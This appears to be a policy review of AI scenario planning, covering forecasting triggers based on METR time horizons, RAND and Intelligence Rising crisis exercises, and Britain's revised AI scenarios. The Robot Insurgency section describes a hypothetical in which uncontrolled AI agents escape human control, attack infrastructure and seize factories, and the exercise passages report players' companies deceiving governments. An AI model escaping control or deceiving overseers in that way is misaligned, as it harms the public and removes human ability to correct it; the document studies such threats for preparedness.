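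The ministry might ask whether insurers will advertise a quarter fewer jobs for claims handlers by the end of 2027. Suppose its advisers think this has a 30% chance if AI slows, 60% if it continues and 90% if it takes off. If adverts do fall that far, the ministry multiplies these figures by the scenarios' original probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, which gives 0.24, 0.09 and 0.045. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the new probabilities are 64%, 24% and 12%. Building in stages now has an expected value of 6.52 and waiting has 6.08, so the answer to one question has changed which plan is better on average.

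Connecting a question to a scenario can be hard. Adverts for claims handlers might fall because of a recession or a merger, and the 30%, 60% and 90% are judgments that nobody can score. Forecasters have also had only modest success with AI. Convergence Analysis cites a review of questions about AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, where the yes-or-no forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.207, better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. In a tournament on existential risks, experts and skilled forecasters debated for months without converging on the danger from AI.

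Sarma and colleagues also suggest improving forecasts by making them conditional on a decision. A minister considering a retraining scheme could then compare the chance of mass layoffs with and without it. A single forecast of 20% wouldn't show whether the scheme would lower that chance.

A number is useful only if people agree on what it refers to. People have disputed the meaning of one result from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But it had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would eventually say that each scenario best matched reality.

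The share of a panel expected to choose a scenario can differ from the probability that most of the panel will choose it. One panellist might be sure that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" and that the rest will choose something slower. Another might think there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and otherwise nobody will. Both would answer 23%, though the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". A scenario's percentage is also not the chance that its description will come true, because the panel had to choose which of only three scenarios "best matched" AI progress. If AI progressed more slowly than even the slow scenario, that scenario would still be the closest match.

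Critics thought this made the published percentages misleading. A defender thought the inaccuracy was minor, and did not share one critic's view that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. The institute agreed to add the "best matching" qualification, but one of the panel's own forecasters had already misread the question. If the labour ministry had put the 23% into its table as the probability that AI takes off, it would have based its choice of plan on a misunderstanding.

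### Why detailed stories are unlikely

The institute's rapid scenario also required large advances by 2030. AI would write Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompete any human software engineer, reduce years of research to days or weeks, and develop new cancer cures without help. Each added detail makes the scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true in full.

Suppose a story about mass layoffs in insurance needs six steps. AI learns to settle routine claims, regulators allow it, insurers buy it, it proves cheaper than staff, insurers dismiss people instead of moving them to other work, and those people can't find similar jobs. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

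The condition "once the earlier ones have happened" matters because the steps are not independent. For example, regulators who have seen AI settle a million claims correctly are more likely to approve it. If someone judged each step separately at 80%, the chance of all six could be anywhere between zero and 80%, depending on how closely they are linked.

The same arithmetic can make a danger look too small. A sceptic can split any story into enough steps to bring its estimated probability close to zero, and other routes may lead to the same result. Three independent routes to mass layoffs, each with a 26% chance, would give a combined chance of about 60%. The ministry should therefore estimate the probability of the outcome it has to deal with, such as 500,000 claims within eight months, and use the stories to check that it hasn't forgotten a route.

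### Triggers

A ministry that builds in stages can use triggers to decide when to start the next stage. A trigger is an observable event or threshold, set in advance, that prompts officials to review or change a plan. For example, Sarma and colleagues say that planners who assumed advanced AI was a long way off should reconsider if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

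Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security officials respond as soon as a laboratory demonstrates a dangerous capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Labour policy can wait for evidence such as layoffs and falling wages. But Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that benefit reforms and retraining programmes take years to set up. A labour ministry therefore needs an early trigger for building the system and a later one for paying people.

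The review recommends explicit triggers in its summary, but then warns against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. Its reason is that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are also hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI has crossed them.

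That history could equally support binding triggers. Policy may have stayed the same partly because nobody had promised to do anything when AI passed those exams. Whether a response should be automatic probably depends on how reliable the measure is. In the United States, extra weeks of unemployment benefits can become available automatically once a state's unemployment rate passes a set level, and few people dispute how to count the unemployed. Measures of AI capability are less settled, so when one crosses a threshold, a named official should have to reconsider the plan within a few weeks and publish the decision.

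### Eighty hours

The several-week software project is close enough to an existing measure to try out. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November 2026, when public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on largely software-based tasks and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

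Two working weeks are 80 hours. Going from 27 hours to 80 takes log₂(80/27) ≈ 1.57 doublings, or about 5.6 months at that rate, so models would reach the threshold in May 2027. This is an extrapolation, not a forecast by METR, and the trend could break at any point. If it held, officials who reviewed their plans every November would find out about six months late, when the horizon was around 270 hours. Defining "several weeks" as four weeks instead of two would delay the trigger by only one doubling.

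Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They think that if transformative AI is possible in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow and governments should track several indicators continuously. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 needed two updates before the end of that year because AI had advanced.

The ministry also has to allow time to act. Suppose it wants the payment system ready when models' time horizon reaches 80 hours, and building it takes a year. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so construction should begin when it reaches 8 hours. Models probably passed that point in early 2026. With the seven-month doubling time that Hobbs and colleagues used for the OECD's scenarios, construction could begin at about 24 hours. A trigger that looks cautious can therefore be too late, and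 how late depends on the growth rate, which has been changing.

### How well the trend can carry a trigger

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and it had to estimate the times for some tasks because nobody had succeeded at them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

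If the 27 hours were wrong by that factor, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At the same doubling time, models would reach 80 hours in 1.3 to 10 months. The ministry could not predict the month, but an annual review would be too slow anywhere in that range. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might still affect the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those people would have finished faster, and the long tasks would look shorter than they are.

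Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. Using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those which take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to distrust trends that include the years when models were progressing from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks. It matters less for the step from 27 hours to 80, since difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length above 30 minutes.

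Individual measurements can be very noisy. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly. An official whose trigger was 40 hours could not have ruled out that the model had already crossed it.

Cotra's forecast illustrates the risk of reacting too fast to one result. In January 2026 she predicted the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to her original forecast, although the two are not strictly comparable because METR had by then introduced new, harder tasks.

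The 50% success rate is another weakness, because a firm would not replace its staff with software that failed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons at 80% success, which are shorter. The ministry should write the required success rate into the trigger, or officials will argue about it when a model nears the threshold.

### Benchmarks and real work

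METR's tasks may also be tidier than real jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much the company's own researchers gain from AI agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

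By that evidence, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's real research is a few hours, not 27. If it were three hours and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 80 hours in about 17 months, three times as long as it would take starting from METR's figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks even that projection is too fast. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart at 80% success were 33 times as long as those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google, and that the gap was growing. The exact ratios deserve little confidence because he estimated what METR would have found from the models' scores on other benchmarks. But a gap close to that size would still matter more to the ministry than all the statistical corrections to METR's trend.

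The other trigger, AI automating more than half of AI research, is harder to observe because the evidence is inside the companies. Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check them against the redacted evidence. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sarma and colleagues had expected this difficulty and wanted companies to measure automation in a standard way. They thought outsiders would do far worse if they had to infer it from indirect signs.

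*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. An official could not tell from this estimate whether AI had crossed the 50% threshold, because the same speedup can come from different amounts of automation. Research would go twice as fast if AI did half of it instantly and the other half took as long as before, but also if AI helped people do every task in half the time and automated none of them.

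Lifland and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, responded to the estimate by moving their dates earlier. Unless someone deliberately slows development, they all now expect AI in 2027 to be good enough that a company would prefer automated researchers to its human ones. A few months earlier, the most bullish of them gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. A ministry that had tied its budget to their dates would have had to rewrite it within months. It could instead have used the estimate as a reason to review its plans, and asked separately whether faster AI research meant that insurers would need fewer staff.

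The labour ministry may do best with a trigger based on the work it cares about. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The two leading models roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but one scored 17 points higher on the real tasks. The ministry could ask insurers for a few hundred settled claims, with the names removed, and have experienced handlers grade each new model's decisions without knowing whether a person or a machine made them. It could repeat the test every quarter and begin the next stage of building once a model matched the average handler on nine claims out of ten.

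## Crisis exercises on advanced AI

Organisations run tabletop exercises to find gaps in their plans before a real emergency. A labour ministry, for example, might set a trigger, see AI models reach it, and then discover that nobody knows who is allowed to start the next stage.

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has applied the idea to advanced AI, bringing officials and analysts together in two-hour sessions to respond to an invented AI crisis. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 sessions in about a year up to October 2025, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the centre has now run hundreds of sessions.

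### From invitation to report

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) doubt that the US government will write most of its AGI policy in advance, because AGI's effects could be very large and nobody knows what form they will take. They expect policy to develop through crises instead, and want officials to practise on invented crises first. Their exercises adapt an older RAND method called "Day After".

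The team first writes a crisis scenario set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. They then invite 10 to 16 people, who don't have to prepare. For the exercises that Smith and colleagues describe, the team started with current and former officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, added people from agencies whose work AGI might affect, and followed up recommendations from invitees and RAND's own experts.

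Participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. Each represents the interests of one office, such as the Treasury, but need not imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the group and answers questions. The participants then debate several courses of action that their fictional staff have drawn up, and finish the first turn by recommending what the president should do.

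In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse. The group repeats the same steps, then reviews its first recommendation in light of what it has learned. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis began.

A notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts later compare the notes from every run of the scenario and publish an after-action report with three lists. The "key issues" are the judgments on which participants' decisions depended. The "capabilities" are things participants wished the government had. The "playbooks" are response plans to be written in advance. Notetakers also record needs that participants only implied, so some entries are the analysts' inferences.

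The team kept the format to two hours so that they could repeat it with many different groups. This limits what each group can discover, because participants have no time to look up a statute or call an agency and often have to guess what the government can do.

The second turn is also written in advance, so the crisis develops the same way whatever participants recommended in the first turn, and they never learn whether their plan would have worked.

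### An attack of unknown origin

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. One week later in the story, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

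Four groups played this scenario in 2025. Smith and colleagues' figures for each group add up to 50 participants: 17 current or former government principals and staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current or former officials, while another group of 12 included one current or former official and nine junior analysts.

Participants in every group wanted to know who had attacked, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter China around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they thought they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. A government that mobilised against China in the first week would find it very hard to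 ask for its help a week later.

They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options, but the term does not fit all of them, since isolating a healthy data centre would disrupt the businesses that rely on it. They are closer to a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many futures.

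All four groups wanted to shut down the machines most at risk while leaving the rest running, but were unsure whether the government could do so. It would need to know which systems were in use, which were vulnerable and which companies could switch them off. Some of those companies are abroad. Some participants thought off switches would have to be physical, because attackers might disable a software switch. When participants tried to decide which infrastructure to disconnect first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

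Many participants thought existing capabilities were insufficient even for the first attack, and that an effective response to AI agents that had already spread so far might be nearly impossible. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. They also wanted a plan to find, track and shut down compromised machines, and believed nobody in the US government had done the thinking needed to write one. One group pointed out that officials might be unable to coordinate any response because the agents would probably have compromised the phone and internet systems too.

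The two groups that discussed how to communicate with the public agreed that the government needed a message, but disagreements remained over what it should be. Some participants wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The script partly explains these results. The first turn asked participants to consider who was behind the attack, and the scenario already had the government weighing military options and a shutdown of digital systems, so it is unsurprising that every group discussed attribution and shutdowns. The finding that the responses were incompatible is more informative, because it shows how harmful a wrong guess could be. Smith and colleagues could also have counted how many groups recommended moving against China before learning that it was not to blame. They made small changes to the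 scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, so some differences between the groups may come from those changes rather than from the participants.

### Three other crises

RAND has used the same format for quite different emergencies, and its after-action reports share the title *Infinite Potential*.

| Scenario | Games reported | Crisis | What participants most wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a crash programme to build AGI, then a US company says it already has it | A way to check such claims quickly, and a framework for working with AI companies |
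| Robot Insurgency | 4, with 50 people | An unexplained cyberattack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents | Rapid attribution, resilient infrastructure and a response plan |
| Viral Uplift | 10, with 119 people | A virus designed with AI causes a pandemic, and others seek similar weapons | Biological surveillance and early warning |

In the Two Moonshots exercise, intelligence agencies report that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says its system has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks for government support. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that participants disagreed over how to respond. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed up American companies, for example by relaxing energy regulations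 or giving companies access to classified data. Those more worried about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

Predd and colleagues trace much of the split to whether participants thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought so felt they had little time and favoured bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' views on timing also depended on what they meant by AGI. The exercise could not show who was right, but it identified a question that the government could ask analysts to study before a company makes such an announcement. RAND scenario writers had reached the same question by interviewing AI researchers about the global balance of power.

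In Viral Uplift, the virus escapes by accident. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports that participants debated whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. They also discussed whether to restrict AI models or focus on the groups most likely to misuse them, and how much security should be allowed to slow science and commerce. Their highest priority was biological surveillance, which would also help against a natural outbreak, so the case for it does not depend on how likely an AI-designed virus is.

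The exercises closest to our labour ministry's problem are about the economy. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) combines observations from 26 games with two scenarios in which advanced AI causes profound economic disruption. It reports what participants thought a country would need if economic stability, the legitimacy of its institutions and control over the technology were all at risk of collapse. This partly delivers the synthesis across scenarios that RAND's team promised in 2025, but it covers only two scenarios, both about economic disruption.

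*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), by another RAND team, examines what people outside government could do, drawing on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research. It recommends that companies developing the most advanced AI set up separate risk departments, and that smaller businesses using AI at least name a responsible executive and list where they use it. Large customers and insurers could reward safer developers. Employers, unions and charities could prepare for job losses by planning retraining and moves to other work. Because the paper pools the three kinds of evidence, its recommendations cannot be credited to the exercises alone.

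### What keeps coming up

Participants in both Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency wanted the government to be able to assess an AI system quickly, whether to test a company's claim or to trace an attack. They also wanted officials and AI companies to agree in advance how they would work together, because the companies employ most of the people who understand the technology. Participants in Viral Uplift similarly wanted better monitoring, but mostly of diseases and the spread of weapons. China also came up in the first two scenarios, both as a rival and as a government whose help the United States might need.

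This repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gregory Smith co-wrote all three reports and the analysts use the same headings for each scenario. If they ask what capabilities a group lacked, they will always get a list. People in almost any emergency would like better information and closer cooperation with industry, so such general demands reveal little about AI. Specific demands are more useful. For instance, officials could start work on a register of which robots and drones can be switched off remotely, and by whom.

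The four reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and the economy cover 46 of the hundreds of games RAND says it has run. Some of the others may have served mainly to train the participants. A short public record of every game, listing the scenario, the kinds of participants and the recommendations, would let outsiders check whether the published findings are typical.

Other exercises have involved serving senior officials and lawmakers. RAND Europe ran three with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, developed with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026)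 describes a Washington exercise on a conflict over Taiwan, in which members of the House of Representatives faced simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Such participants are better placed than junior analysts to know what their own institutions can do and to fix the gaps they find.

### A race between four teams

Participants in RAND's exercises usually play members of one government, and the designers decide how everyone else behaves. In Intelligence Rising, a game by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, the players compete against each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in all, or about four and a half hours each.

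The exercise usually has four teams, two playing the US and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything from signing a treaty to blockading Taiwan. It also divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which. Teams make these choices without knowing what the others are doing, and can keep some choices secret afterwards.

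The facilitator then decides what happens. Each team has a budget and scores for its diplomatic, military and cyber power, and dice rolls settle many uncertain outcomes. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", the designers' term for AI whose effects would be comparable to those of farming or the steam engine. A team that deploys it normally has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe, and players' earlier work on safety affects the odds.

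Three of the game's designers, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, also ran the games and supplied the lessons. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form describing the main events after each game, but did so for only 17 of the 43. Alexander Saeri, a researcher who had not run any games, gave the facilitators copies of their own forms to refresh their memories. The three agreed on the questions they would answer: what decision-makers need to know about AI, which storylines kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own minds. They wrote their answers separately, then met with Saeri to group and label them.

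They remember that companies usually raced one another and urged governments to take safety seriously, while often neglecting it themselves. Governments responded slowly, and mostly to problems that had already appeared. Teams frequently stole AI secrets. Chinese companies worked closely with their government, while American companies more often deceived theirs. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it deploying the most advanced AI. Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were rare, and teams often broke them.

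No team postponed deploying the most advanced AI over an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game and many players already knew about the risks. Games tended to end better when governments cooperated early or paused before that stage.

Running the game also made the facilitators more worried that an AI race could lead to war. They became more willing to accept China winning such a race if Western countries kept their autonomy, because they came to see that outcome as far better than a global catastrophe.

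### How much of this is in the rules?

Several of these lessons restate design decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments regulate them or invest in anticipating what comes next. They then observed that governments struggled to keep up, which was almost unavoidable because a government team had only two policy actions every two years.

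Their finding that nationalising an AI company is easier in China than in the US has a similar source. When the US team tried it, the facilitator added extra tests to represent opposition in Congress or the courts. This may well be realistic, but it rests on what the designers knew about American politics, and the 43 games provide no further evidence for it.

Players' assumptions also affect the results. Facilitators describe the Chinese government in the games as fairly consistent in trying to reduce the worst risks, and more predictable than the American one. But 34 of the 43 games took place in Europe or the United States, one in Singapore and the rest online, and the players were mostly young, educated and interested in AI risk, so their performance shows how such people imagine Chinese leaders. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that many players felt less comfortable playing Chinese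 roles than Western ones, and that even Americans had trouble switching between presidents of different parties.

The players' refusal to delay deployment depends less on the rules, because they had the option and turned it down. But it probably overstates how unwilling real companies would be to delay. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when waiting meant ending the game without seeing what happened. Unlike players, executives who deploy dangerous AI have to live with the consequences. The designers could test whether this matters by letting play continue for several turns after deployment and seeing whether teams become more cautious.

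In 2019 the game's designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously. By 2024 they thought the game's pace had been closer to the truth than their own estimates. This is a single success that the designers identified in hindsight, and it does not make the game's portrayal of politics more reliable. They also acknowledge that the game gave start-ups only a minor role, although small companies came to lead much of the innovation.

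### What can be inferred

Exercises are most convincing when they reveal a gap that someone can check. If nobody playing the US cabinet knows which agency can order a manufacturer to switch off its robots, government lawyers can find out whether any agency has that power. But the players' not knowing of a plan does not prove that none exists. Two-thirds of the participants in Robot Insurgency were analysts, and another office may have had a plan they had never seen.

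Claims about how often something happens are much weaker. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI. The RAND team invited people through its own contacts, but even if it had drawn the groups at random from everyone who might handle such a crisis, that result would be compatible with as few as about 40% of all possible groups wanting one. Smith and colleagues say they sought varied experience because it brings more issues to light. That is a good way to compile a list of problems, but it doesn't show how common each opinion is among officials.

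Designers also choose the crisis, and their choice can unintentionally decide the result. The labour ministry's planned payment system could handle 350,000 claims after three months. Officials will be reassured if the scenario has 300,000 claims by then, and will ask for more money if it has 400,000. Either number would be invented, so the exercise would not show how many claims to expect.

Organisers choose different crises partly because they have different things to lose. RAND's participants mostly defend the United States. According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been rehearsing how the public and the government might turn against them after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. Neither exercise addresses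 the concerns of a ministry responsible for people who lose their jobs.

Girven answers worries about realism by saying that RAND's aim is "not prediction but preparedness". This is partly fair, because a fire drill can be useful even in a building that never burns, but a government with a limited budget still has to choose which crises to prepare for. An after-action report also improves a government's preparedness only if someone acts on it. Pandemic exercises offer some evidence on the separate question of whether people who take part in exercises perform better in real emergencies.

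Neither RAND nor the Intelligence Rising team compared its players with similar people who had spent the same time reading a briefing or discussing the problem without a game, so it is unclear whether role-playing added anything. The Intelligence Rising facilitators had the impression that players came to take transformative AI more seriously and became humbler about planning, but they acknowledge that this impression comes from conversations with players during and just after the games. Other researchers have been surveying and interviewing players to measure the effect properly.

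Smith and colleagues want to run Robot Insurgency again with participants who can trace the attack quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure, to see how much each improvement helps. This could bring RAND's work closer to an experiment. If they randomly assigned groups to the different versions, and had outsiders judge the recommendations without knowing which version a group had played, they could show whether faster attribution changes decisions. The results would still apply only to decisions in a game, where participants don't risk their jobs or an election by deciding badly.

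Facilitators who evaluate their own game have an obvious incentive to find it informative. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising were paid for some sessions, though roughly half of the games were unpaid. They list their biases at length, including that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation and regularly shared their experiences. They would like other teams to build their own AI games and compare results. If games with different rules produced similar results, that would be better evidence than another 43 sessions of the same game, provided that the designers had not all relied on the same assumptions.

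The labour ministry can avoid most of these problems by setting a narrower goal for its exercise. When officials rehearse the scenario in which the three insurers dismiss their claims staff, a notetaker could write down every power, fund or computer system that anyone assumes exists. The next morning, a named official would start checking whether each one exists.

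## How published AI scenarios compare with what happened

A crisis exercise can be useful even if the crisis never happens. But a ministry that tests a retraining scheme against five scenarios is assuming that together they cover roughly what will happen in the next few years. Several AI scenarios are now old enough to check against what happened.

A scenario set fails if events move outside the range it covers, or if an assumption shared by all its scenarios proves false. One scenario not happening does not make the set a failure, because the scenarios differ and most will turn out largely wrong. How soon a set fails also matters. Officials will have had years of use from a set written for 2030 that goes out of date in 2029, but if it goes out of date after two years, a ministry may still be legislating for a scheme that it tested against that set.

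As with the OECD's very wide range, a set deserves credit only to the extent that it ruled something out.

### The British revision

The Government Office for Science drafted its first AI scenarios for the November 2023 summit and published them in April 2025, warning that parts might soon become dated. It replaced them in June 2026, less than 14 months after publication.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes |
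|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI keeps improving, but firms adopt less of it |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | More about the benefits of open models; capability score cut from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption score raised from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety score cut from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | |
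| None | Augmented Growth | New, to balance risks with opportunities |

Events forced the first of these changes. In the AI Disappoints scenario, AI has improved only somewhat since the early 2020s, investors are looking for the next big development, and uptake is mixed. By early 2026 this was already hard to believe. The Government Office for Science notes that METR's time horizon for software had reached 12 hours by February 2026, up from about 4 minutes in March 2024. ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. The office now thinks AI is unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", so the lowest-progress scenario in its range had become unlikely with four years of the scenario period left.

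Slow Burn keeps part of the old story, with a market correction in 2028 in which many start-ups collapse and slower progress after that year. Investors can evidently be disappointed by a technology even when it has become much better, which the first edition did not make clear.

The rest of the 2023 range has held up better. The office still expects, as it did in 2023, that a few large companies will dominate the most advanced AI for several years. The rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which in the office's view ended America's uncontested lead in January 2025, also fell within the range, since the "Wild West" scenario had authoritarian states running their own systems.

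Some of the other revisions correct mistakes that the office could have caught in 2023. For example, the office raised the adoption score for Transformation Economy because many firms would have to use AI before job losses became widespread, which was just as true when it wrote the first edition.

The office does not list the shift from narrow to general systems, which may matter more to our labour ministry than the changes it does list. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, narrow systems built for particular tasks displaced people. In Transformation Economy, a general system can do most of what a remote worker does. If a specialised program takes over insurance claims, the ministry can sensibly retrain claims handlers for other office work, but a general system may be able to do those new jobs as well. A department that had tested its retraining plan against the 2023 scenario would need to test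 it again.

The merger is the least convincing change. According to the office, Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge overlapped, and both did involve very capable AI that might stop behaving as people intended. But on the office's own scores, they had little else in common. Access is wide open and use is low in the first, while in the second a few companies control the best systems, which are rapidly becoming part of everyday life. Their differences on the five axes add up to 11 points, and only one of the ten pairs in the 2023 set was further apart. Two pairs that differed by 5 points stayed separate. The scores are too rough to be conclusive, but the new set no longer has a scenario in which the most advanced AI is freely available.

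### Scores that move with the technology

The office moved the whole capability scale up between the 2023 and 2026 editions, so their scores are not comparable. A score of 1 meant AI only somewhat better than that of the early 2020s in the 2023 edition, but in the 2026 edition it means AI that writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity.

Officials described far more capable systems in 2026 than in 2023, but the average capability score across the five scenarios fell from 3.6 to 2.6, which could be misread as officials becoming less impressed by AI. Open Frontier's score fell from 3 to 1, although its AI is probably more capable than the "moderately capable" systems of the scenario it replaced.

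A scale that starts from the present suits a department writing policy today because it shows how much could still change, but it is poorly suited to recording progress over time. Hobbs and colleagues at the OECD tied the upper part of their scale to human performance, so a later edition could reuse the scale and show what had changed.

The annex and the main text also give different distribution scores for Slow Burn, so a reader cannot tell whether the office raised the 2023 score of 1 by one step or two.

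### The lowest setting, six months on

The lower end of the 2026 set can already be tested. The office defines the minimum plausible capability for 2030 as AI that supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". Slow Burn and Open Frontier both use this setting, and in both, AI is still limited in its ability to produce novel insights, complete open-ended tasks and retain what it learns after deployment. If AI has already surpassed any part of this minimum, that part was set too low.

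The results that mathematicians and AI companies announced between September and December 2026 are a good test, although the human contribution varied widely. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude and guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. An official could describe this as AI supporting a discovery, but only barely.

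The invariant subspace problem is harder to fit into the scenario. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator of a certain kind must map some smaller part of its space into itself. In December, Anthropic published a proof that the answer is no. An internal model found the argument and the company's researchers confirmed it, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). Three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, also credited AI with all the main ideas behind a new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes them calling their own intellectual intervention "minimal".

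In a fourth result, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The proof is correct either way, but the dispute makes it weak evidence about what the agents could have done without a human idea to start from.

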